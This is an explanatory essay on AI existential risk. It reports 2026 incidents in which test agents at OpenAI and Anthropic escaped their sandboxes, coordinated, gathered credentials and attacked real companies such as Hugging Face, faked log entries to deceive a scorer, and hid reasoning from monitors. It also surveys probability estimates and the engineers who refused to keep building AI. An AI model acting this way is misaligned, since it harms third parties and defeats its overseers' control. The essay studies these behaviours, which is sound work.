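In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, with fewer safeguards than its products have. The agents got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the attack for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works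 for Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and most of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

The agents were trying to pass their exercises, many of which were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and those accounted for 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with each other. The agents expected a scoring program to reject answers obtained by cheating, so they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, and the attack did not improve their scores.

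Some of the agents' behavior looks like power-seeking as a means to an end. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own exercises and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 were labeled as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 66 as having a broader interest in gaining shared infrastructure or credentials. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail.

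Several agents, however, ran experiments that would probably end their own runs in failure, because the results would help the others. This conflicts with the popular image of an AI system that refuses to be switched off, but it is consistent with instrumental convergence. Under that theory, survival is valuable only as long as it serves some other aim, and ending a run sometimes served these agents' aim better than continuing it.

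In their reasoning, agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. One hesitated over the harm to real infrastructure but continued after another agent posted permission and a six-minute deadline. None tried to alert a human. At least a fifth showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some faked entries. In every case the investigators saw, the stated purpose was to deceive the scoring program rather than people.

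That last finding is reassuring, but the investigators treat it with caution. Because the transcripts were so long, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors, often adopted the point of view of the agents it was analysing, and could have misled the investigators without their noticing.

Anthropic's incidents involved single agents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic later found a fourth. According to the instructions they were given, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, 15 systems installed it,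 and the model then reached a real security company's database.

Anthropic first said that the models carried out the attacks because they believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation as too strong. Its researchers had rerun the Mythos 5 case from various points, changing the evidence the model saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this a combination of recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

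In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it concluded that its surroundings were real. That may have been luck, because it continued in most reruns.

In the same assessment, Anthropic reports finding no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. Its models were careless about harm while doing what someone had asked, which is a form of misalignment but very different from planning to escape human control.

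### Were the tests contrived?

Both companies had asked their models to hack something and had switched off safeguards that customers get. Some of the exercises had no solution, and a person given an impossible task might also look for a way out. It would be wrong to infer much from these exercises about how the models behave in ordinary use, and Anthropic itself thinks the same behaviour is unlikely there.

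Later experiments have the same weakness. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation. The drop suggests that training can reduce the problem, but neither figure is an estimate of what would happen on the real internet.

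The tests were contrived, but the models escaped them and attacked real businesses. No researcher at either company had designed an exercise in which that would happen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. People will also give agents impossible tasks outside laboratories, usually without knowing that the tasks are impossible.

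The incidents are strong evidence that capable models can pursue a goal in harmful ways that nobody intended. They are weaker evidence for Carlsmith's fourth premise, which requires agents in general use to cause more than $1 trillion of damage. By the figures he cites, Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion and the Chernobyl disaster about $770 billion. The theft of a few databases falls far short of that threshold. He gave the premise 65% because he expected some developers to take risks that others would refuse, and competition to pressure the others to follow. He left 35% against it partly because he expected smaller failures to frighten people into fixing the problem first.

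### Correcting failures in time

Carlsmith thought people might well contain a series of worsening failures. An incident could prompt product recalls, new laws or international agreements, and a frightening enough one could bring bans that now seem out of reach. He pointed out that nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in some countries, and that societies have declined to clone people, mainly for ethical reasons.

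The summer of 2026 was an early test of this hope, and OpenAI did poorly at first. One of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp what this behavior meant. The tests resumed, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. OpenAI says its monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but nobody had applied it to those tests.

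The later response was much stronger. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. OpenAI quarantined the main model, paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run. This is roughly the feedback Carlsmith described, and it came while the damage was small.

It is less certain that a warning would come in time again. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Predicting that there will be no more seems too strong, given how many incidents METR has already found, but warnings could still stop. The agents at OpenAI put their intentions in writing, whereas Carlsmith describes how an agent with long-term aims might behave well for years, because openly seeking power would risk detection, and change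 course only when its chances improved.

### Recursive self-improvement

Correcting mistakes takes time, and recursive self-improvement could reduce the time available. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of task AI models can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, if a government takes a year to respond to an incident, the length grows eightfold in the meantime, and its new rules would be designed for systems that were already obsolete. If automated research halved the doubling time, the length would grow 64-fold.

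Misalignment might also accumulate. A model that helps train its successor could pass on its flaws through the data it writes or the tests it designs. Anthropic warns that misalignment that is rare today could become more frequent and less understood with each generation. People would then depend on AI systems to check other AI systems, which already causes problems. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

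As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase. On a standard test of making a training program run faster, the best model in April 2026 achieved a speed-up of about 52 times, compared with about 3 times for the best model a year earlier. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

Choosing what to work on is harder for the models. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and asked models to suggest the next step. A Claude model acting as judge rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time. In other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

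Nobody has shown that AI can run the whole process of AI development, and other bottlenecks would remain if it could. Experiments need computing hardware, and Anthropic's staff already struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. Kapoor and colleagues take recursive self-improvement seriously, but they argue that most tests of it measure easily checked tasks, where AI does best. This is a good objection to forecasts of an intelligence explosion within months. But even a moderate speed-up is enough to make laws and safety research fall further behind, which would make problems harder to correct.

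Faster research could also help safety. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem about how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between poor and ideal performance in about a week, and the agents closed 97%. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, and humans had chosen the problem and the scoring. If results like that carry over to harder problems, automation might improve control as quickly as it improves capabilities, but nobody knows which will improve faster.

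### Would institutions slow it down?

Permanently disempowering humanity would take far more than breaking into computers. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They favour many defences against AI's risks, of which alignment is only one, and consider society's resilience the most neglected.

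The position's emphasis has changed since Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. That essay compared AI with electricity and the internet, and objected to treating it like a separate species. The 2026 version accepts that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. It therefore objects to the later steps of Carlsmith's argument without denying that powerful agents are coming.

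The objection is strong where AI would need people's cooperation. An AI system can't run the world's farms, armies and power stations until somebody connects it to them, and most organisations do that slowly. Someone persuaded by this might lower Carlsmith's probability that the damage grows into permanent disempowerment from 40% to 10%. With the first two premises at 100%, the overall probability would fall from about 10% to about 2.5%.

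But slow institutions don't obstruct every route to a loss of control. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which had never adopted them. AI companies, where a loss of control would probably start, adopt their own technology faster than anyone. Parliaments and treaty negotiators are also slow, which delays the remedies. Carlsmith points out that an AI system could gain much of its power peacefully, by providing services that people pay for. In that case, slow adoption would delay the danger without removing it.

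Both sides could be partly right. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) observes that predictions of imminent superintelligence combine a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about speed and scale. A sceptic can accept the direction but reject the speed. Carlsmith's argument depends mainly on the direction, because he did not assume an explosion in AI's abilities or a single system that takes over the world. Institutions could move slowly and still hand over a great deal of control by 2070.

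### Is losing power always a catastrophe?

Carlsmith's last premise is that a permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future would be an existential catastrophe. He gave this a 95% probability, rather than treating it as true by definition, because he used the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, under which an existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential. The AI systems that replaced us could conceivably create a good future, perhaps because any sufficiently intelligent mind comes to see what is right.

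Carlsmith doubts that AI systems would become moral just by becoming more intelligent. A program built to lose at chess would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent, even if it learned exactly what people mean by a good move. He thinks sharing power with AI systems might someday be right, particularly if they turn out to be conscious, but he worries that people will lose power by accident, before they understand what they are giving up.

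### Multiplying six uncertain numbers

Multiplying the probabilities of a series of premises can make a risk look smaller than it is. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the total. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, and ten give 35%. People also struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they estimate the later ones. Living through a trillion dollars of damage from AI agents, for example, would probably change those estimates. Catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false, which is why Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two to his total.

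*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects to how Carlsmith frames the question. Carlsmith asks how likely it is that everything needed for a disaster happens. One could instead ask how likely it is that humanity does everything needed to reach lasting safety, and multiplying the probabilities of those steps would make safety look improbable. A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* noted that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed very confident to the commenter.

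In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied that assessing a claim without splitting it into premises can also mislead, because it can hide how many things have to go wrong. As a partial check, he condensed his six premises into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is weak evidence, since he already knew the result of the six-premise version.

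He also had two reasons to suspect that his estimate was too high. The argument describes one very specific way the future could go, and such predictions are usually wrong. And most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already worried about AI.

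## How likely a catastrophe is, and how far the estimates can be trusted

Carlsmith's 5% was one person's estimate. Other researchers have collected estimates from thousands of people, and some employees of AI companies have published their own. The figures range from effectively zero to 99%, partly because people disagree and partly because they are estimating different things.

### Surveys of AI researchers

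In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version in October 2025.

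The result is a range because AI Impacts asked several versions of the question. The 38% comes from a version that told researchers to assume AI would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100% probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The 51% comes from a question about people being unable to control advanced AI, to which the median answer was 10%. AI Impacts also asked, more generally, how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16%.

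These answers are inconsistent. If people lose control of AI and die as a result, AI advances have caused their extinction, so the figure for the general question should have been higher. No researcher saw both questions, so the inconsistency is in the group's answers rather than any individual's. Perhaps naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. The forecasts of AI progress were even less consistent. The researchers' combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every job only by 2116, although a job is little more than a set of tasks.

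The median probability that researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes from AI has stayed at 5% in every edition of the survey since 2016. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

Such a researcher may rarely think about extinction until somebody asks. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed answers that 4,260 researchers gave in the summer of 2024. Asked for their biggest worry, only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, against 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. The paper concludes that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology. These answers are consistent with the 5% median, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and worry more about something that is already happening. But they suggest that many respondents to the 2023 survey made up their numbers on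 the spot.

More recent studies have mostly asked about smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 areas of risk and, in 18 of them, gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if present trends continued. More than a million deaths counted as catastrophic, but so did a loss of more than $100 billion, a threshold Hurricane Katrina exceeded. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which both experts and skilled forecasters thought a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050. That event also fell far short of extinction. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but had not released the results by October 2025, so the best-known figures on extinction predate the hacking incidents of summer 2026.

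### Superforecasters and specialists

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars, where the outcome is soon known. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. It defined a catastrophe as the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The superforecasters put the chance of AI causing one by 2100 at 2.13%, and the AI specialists put it at 12%, according to a summary that Hadshar wrote with the organisers.

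Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side changed the other's views much, even though the participants had four months to argue and an incentive to share their best arguments. This is discouraging, because exchanging information should narrow a disagreement caused by a lack of it.

By 2025 the organisers could check the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI had improved faster than either group expected. On average, the superforecasters had given the AI results that occurred a probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%.

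The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on green technology, so they are not clearly the better guide. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. Specialists may expect fast progress in their own field, which turned out to be right for AI. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought AI was.

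The superforecasters' 2.13% estimate is probably too low if it depended on slow AI progress. They gave only a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that AI had reached general human-level intelligence, while the specialists gave 9%. The specialists' better results on AI progress are only weak evidence for their own 12% estimate, though, because predicting how capable AI will become is different from predicting whether it will kill people.

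### What insiders and sceptics believe

Two senior Anthropic employees gave their views on the risk in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one, The Next Web reported. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Nolan.

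Hubinger's estimate implies a much higher risk than the surveys' figures because of its deadline. A constant 10% risk per decade would add up to 1 − 0.9^7.4, or about 54%, by 2100, though he may well expect the danger to be concentrated in the next few years. Marks's remark is harder to use. He gave no figures, and although senior staff know more about the strongest models, some of them may have joined early because they already feared AI.

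More than two dozen sources told the news site Axios in November 2026 that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. According to the sources, some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

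These sources had an advantage over survey respondents, who had not seen the unreleased models. But they were anonymous and not a random sample, and "many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it. Someone can also think a model is too dangerous to release without expecting it to kill everyone.

Other researchers see almost no existential risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who puts the probability at effectively zero, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%. "P(doom)" is the field's slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Many sceptics doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence. O'Donovan and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that enlarging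 current AI systems was unlikely to produce general human-level intelligence. That argument has become somewhat less convincing as the systems have improved.

Another reason for low estimates is that warnings should come before a catastrophe. Schneier quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued that somewhat less intelligent and less belligerent machines would appear long before any that could threaten humanity. The incidents of summer 2026 fit this prediction rather well, and a sceptic can count them as the warning Brooks expected, though people may not make good use of it.

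*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects probability estimates from prominent people, including Yoshua Bengio's 20% and Dario Amodei's 10–25%. The estimates are for quite different events.

| Who | Event | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% (median) |
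| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people cannot control AI | No date | 10% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity in five years | 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | The same | 2100 | 12% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | 5%, later over 10% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills everyone | About 2036 | Over 10% |
| Bengio, 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | No date | 20% |
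| Amodei | AI goes badly wrong on the scale of civilisation | No date | 10–25% |
| LeCun | Existential catastrophe | No date | Effectively zero |
| Yampolskiy | Existential catastrophe | No date | 99% |

Amodei's 10–25% is less alarming than Hubinger's figure, although it looks higher, because civilisation could go badly wrong and leave most people alive.

### No base rate

Nobody has a record of civilisations that built superintelligence, so estimates of catastrophe have no base rate, or frequency of past cases, to start from. An insurer estimating the chance of a house fire can use records of the thousands of houses that burn every year.

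The estimates are also very hard to check. We can check a weather forecaster's 10% forecasts by seeing whether it rains on about a tenth of those days, but human extinction can happen only once. Even survival would be weak evidence. Suppose one person gives extinction by 2100 a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%. They therefore give survival 90% and 99.9%, so if humanity survives, the evidence would favour the second person by only 0.999 to 0.9, or about 1.11 to 1.

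Forecasts of nearer events are easier to check, and AI researchers have been badly wrong about some of them. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within about 27 years. About three years later, as Mills notes, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis. Grace and colleagues had warned that their respondents were experts in AI with no special skill at forecasting.

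People are also bad at expressing small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment from the 2022 tournament that asked college graduates to estimate the existential risk from AI. Their estimates were nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". People who answered 5% in the AI Impacts survey might therefore have meant a far smaller probability.

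AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Katja Grace wrote to defend the survey, replies that anyone who meant 0.0001% would have entered 0% or 1%. It adds that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher answers, although they had presumably come across other rare events. This is a good reply to the idea that 5% is a slip for one in a million, but it doesn't show that respondents could tell 5% from 1%, and most of them probably couldn't.

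### Who answers

Survey results can depend heavily on who chooses to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard University that answered nearly the same question as the AI researchers. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with the researchers' 5%. The slightly different wording and AI's progress between the surveys may explain some of the gap, but people who attend an event on AI risk are likely to be worried about it already.

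Critics suspect a milder form of this in the AI Impacts survey, which had a 15% response rate. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts had left out conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that junior researchers, who get less email, were more likely to reply.

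AI Impacts tried to prevent such bias by describing the topic in its invitation only as the future of AI progress and by offering $50 for a response. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end. The best evidence against such bias comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so campaigners worried about AI can't have produced that figure by answering in large numbers.

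Even if everyone who ignored the AI Impacts invitation would have answered zero, the share giving at least a 10% chance would still be about 6–8%, down from 38–51%. That is more than a thousand of the people AI Impacts reached, and the true share is surely higher. Selection is a worse problem for O'Donovan and colleagues, who invited 99,516 people and analysed answers from about 4% of them.

Specialists in AI risk are even harder to sample fairly. People who find the arguments for danger unconvincing are unlikely to spend a career on them, so most of the people who know the arguments best believe them. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that many skilled AI researchers have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Leaving out the specialists would therefore mean relying on people who may never have considered the arguments.

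### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics regard AI companies' warnings as advertising. Saying that a product could end civilisation implies that it is powerful, and a company that worries in public may look more responsible than its rivals. O'Donovan and colleagues recommend scepticism towards anyone with a financial or political stake in the technology they are assessing. The companies' financial stakes are very large. In September 2026 Nolan reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI at one above $1 trillion. Both were also trying to balance their safety research and public messages about safety against building models that would win customers and "score marketing points".

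But companies have a motive to play down the danger too, because warning that a product might kill its users puts off most customers and invites regulation. According to Nolan, executives at both companies have argued that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time, though companies selling these models could be expected to argue this.

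Marketing could plausibly explain a chief executive's vague talk of civilisational stakes, but it is a poor explanation for Hubinger's admission that his employer has no plan. It also can't explain why researchers gave a median estimate of 5% in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, or why AI Impacts found medians of at least 5% among both academics and industry researchers in 2023. A company's motive to exaggerate is a reason to ignore its own estimate, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

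The charities that fund this research have interests too. *Scientific American* notes that AI Impacts received money from Open Philanthropy, for which Carlsmith wrote his report, and from other backers of effective altruism. That movement has increasingly focused on AI as an existential threat. AI Impacts answers that it could easily find funding for such work and that it spent much of the money paying respondents, to make the sample less biased. The funders probably mainly influenced which questions researchers asked.

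### Borrowed opinions

Averaging many guesses usually improves accuracy because people's errors partly cancel out. In the 2022 tournament, the participants' median forecast was much better than a typical individual's. Errors cancel less when everyone has read the same essays and talked to the same colleagues. If each person's error has a correlation of ρ with everyone else's, averaging n people's guesses is only as accurate as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 2,778 people and a correlation of just 0.1, that comes to about ten. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but a large sample is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

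*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that language models typically answered about 10% when asked the survey's general question. The models learned from human writing, including these surveys and the arguments about them, so their agreement adds almost no independent evidence.

Social pressure can't fully explain the estimates, though. If the tournament's participants had simply copied one another, their estimates should have converged over four months of discussion, unless they were loyal to the groups they came with. The respondents who had hardly thought about AI's effects are also unlikely to have got their 5% estimate from worried colleagues. Some of them may have chosen 5% simply to mean "unlikely, but I can't exclude it".

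### Can a policy rest on such numbers?

O'Donovan and colleagues think surveys should not ask researchers for these probabilities, because doing so treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides their uncertainty. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He told *Scientific American* that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation" about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and drew attention away from more urgent harms. Dietterich would prefer to fund careful studies of each risk and benefit.

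Grace replies in the *FAQ* that policy always involves a bet on the future. A government that lets AI companies proceed without restrictions has implicitly judged the danger to be small enough. She admits the survey's figures are rough, but thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

Her reply refutes anyone who treats an unreliable estimate as an estimate of zero, but it doesn't follow that a government should plug the survey's 5% into a formula. Often it doesn't need to, because very different estimates support the same decision, such as whether to fund a safety programme that costs $10 billion and reduces the risk of extinction by a tenth.

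| Chance of extinction without the programme | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82 million | about $120 |
| 0.1% | 820,000 | about $12,000 |
| 1 in a million | 820 | about $12 million |

The programme is clearly good value whether the chance of catastrophe is 10% or 0.1%, so people whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred could still vote for it together. They would probably disagree about halting AI development for decades, which would mean giving up far more, including any lives that AI might have saved. The estimates matter a great deal to that decision, but they are not good enough to settle it.

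### What "more than trivial" can mean

For practical purposes, a chance of catastrophe is more than trivial if it is high enough to justify serious precautions, even counting only people already born. A 0.1% chance easily meets this definition, while a one-in-a-billion chance does not. The risk is more than trivial on either Hubinger's estimate or the superforecasters'.

Someone who finds both the worried and the sceptical partly convincing can weight each estimate by the chance that it is about right. Equal weights on 10% and 0.1% give an average of about 5%. Giving the 10% estimate only a tenth of the weight still gives 1.1%. Even if the sceptics' own figure were zero, the average would fall below 0.1% only for someone more than 99% confident that the 10% estimate is wrong.

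A weakness of this argument is that it gives influence to anyone who names a large number. A cult that puts the chance of the world ending at 100% would raise everyone's average even if its members got only 1% of the weight. Most people sensibly give them far less, because the cult has no evidence and its earlier predictions have failed. So the weight given to an estimate has to depend on the quality of the arguments for it rather than on how confident or numerous its supporters are.

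The worried researchers deserve more weight than the cult because AI agents have broken out of their tests, and AI has progressed faster than most forecasters predicted, including the sceptics who did best on other subjects. This evidence doesn't establish a 10% chance of catastrophe, and a careful sceptic can still settle on 1% or a little less. But being 99% sure that the worried researchers are wrong about the risk would require much better evidence of safety than anyone has produced.

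## Engineers who refuse, what they decline to do, and why

Engineers who fear that AI could kill everyone disagree about whether to work on it. Evan Hubinger puts the chance of this happening within a decade above 10% and still works at Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, who shares Hubinger's fear, quit. Both are worried about future systems. Hubinger considers the risk from present models low, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, and Coxon has also said that AI does not yet threaten civilisation.

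### What counts as refusal

Refusal means declining, for moral reasons, to work on AI development. People can refuse by resigning, by never taking such a job, or by turning down a particular task while keeping the job. Leaving because of exhaustion or for better pay doesn't count as refusal.

Leaving one employer doesn't count as refusal if the person would do the same work for a rival. Coxon only changed employers earlier in 2026, when he left OpenAI for Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. His refusal came in September, when he left Anthropic and the whole industry.

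Whistleblowing means revealing wrongdoing that outsiders don't know about. Axios' *Scoop* called Coxon a whistleblower in its headline. Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, had urged AI whistleblowers to testify and invited Coxon to a hearing on 5 October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). But the journalist Ian Krietzberg, quoted in Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026), said that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" because he had revealed nothing secret about either company's practices. Krietzberg is right, except that Coxon did say that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in the press. The distinction could matter because one bill before the council would give whistleblowers part of any fines that AI companies pay after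 reported violations, and Coxon has not reported a violation.

A protest is a public objection meant to change what other people do, and protesters can keep their jobs. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development, but signing it didn't commit them to stop work. A refuser may stop work without telling anyone. Coxon both refused and protested. He asked other employees whether to keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Nolan describes him as calling on them to follow his lead, but they could call for different conditions without resigning.

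In a strike, workers stop work together to win a demand and plan to return when they get it. In a consumer boycott, customers refuse to buy. Legal conscientious objection is an exemption that a state grants from a duty it would otherwise enforce, usually military service. Engineers have no legal duty to build AI, so they need nobody's permission to refuse. But an engineer who refuses to work on a training run may lose the job, whereas the law protects a recognised objector to military service.

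### Jacob Coxon

Coxon, who is 27 and studied mathematics at Cambridge, joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on pretraining there and later at Anthropic. He announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). He had worked on capabilities, whereas many of the best-known researchers who had left AI companies with public warnings had worked on safety.

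He told *TIME* that no single breakthrough had made him leave. In the interview, which appears in The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said he left because things were obviously speeding up and "they're not under control". His main evidence of the speed was AI's progress in mathematics, which he feared would spread to AI research and then accelerate itself. For the lack of control, he mainly cited the attack on Hugging Face. He also told Axios that models now detect when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". That makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

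In his resignation thread, which Revkin (2026) reprints in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, Coxon predicts that AI systems will soon be superhuman, able to "hack anything" and to acquire real power and resources. He writes that the people building them "earnestly believe" that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He says many at OpenAI continue because they have not taken in what is at stake. In his account, people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they have to build such systems first.

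Coxon rejects Anthropic's reasoning on two grounds. First, he objects to a company deciding for itself to enter the race, calling this a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (an office chat program). Second, he argues that trying to solve alignment in a hurry should require "extraordinary confidence" that there is no better course, and he thinks there is one. He is optimistic about agreements between American companies to slow down, and thinks preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

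His objection about who decides doesn't depend much on the level of risk. Even if Anthropic's staff were right that racing gave humanity its best chance, a few thousand people would still have made that decision for everyone else. The burden-of-proof argument is easier to challenge. Someone could accept everything Coxon believes about the danger and still conclude that a careful company should stay in front, because they think an agreement with OpenAI is unlikely and one with China even less likely. Coxon told Axios that the fear at Anthropic of OpenAI and China sometimes seemed excessive and helped people justify pushing ahead. That is his impression after a few months at the company, and others there with the same information disagree.

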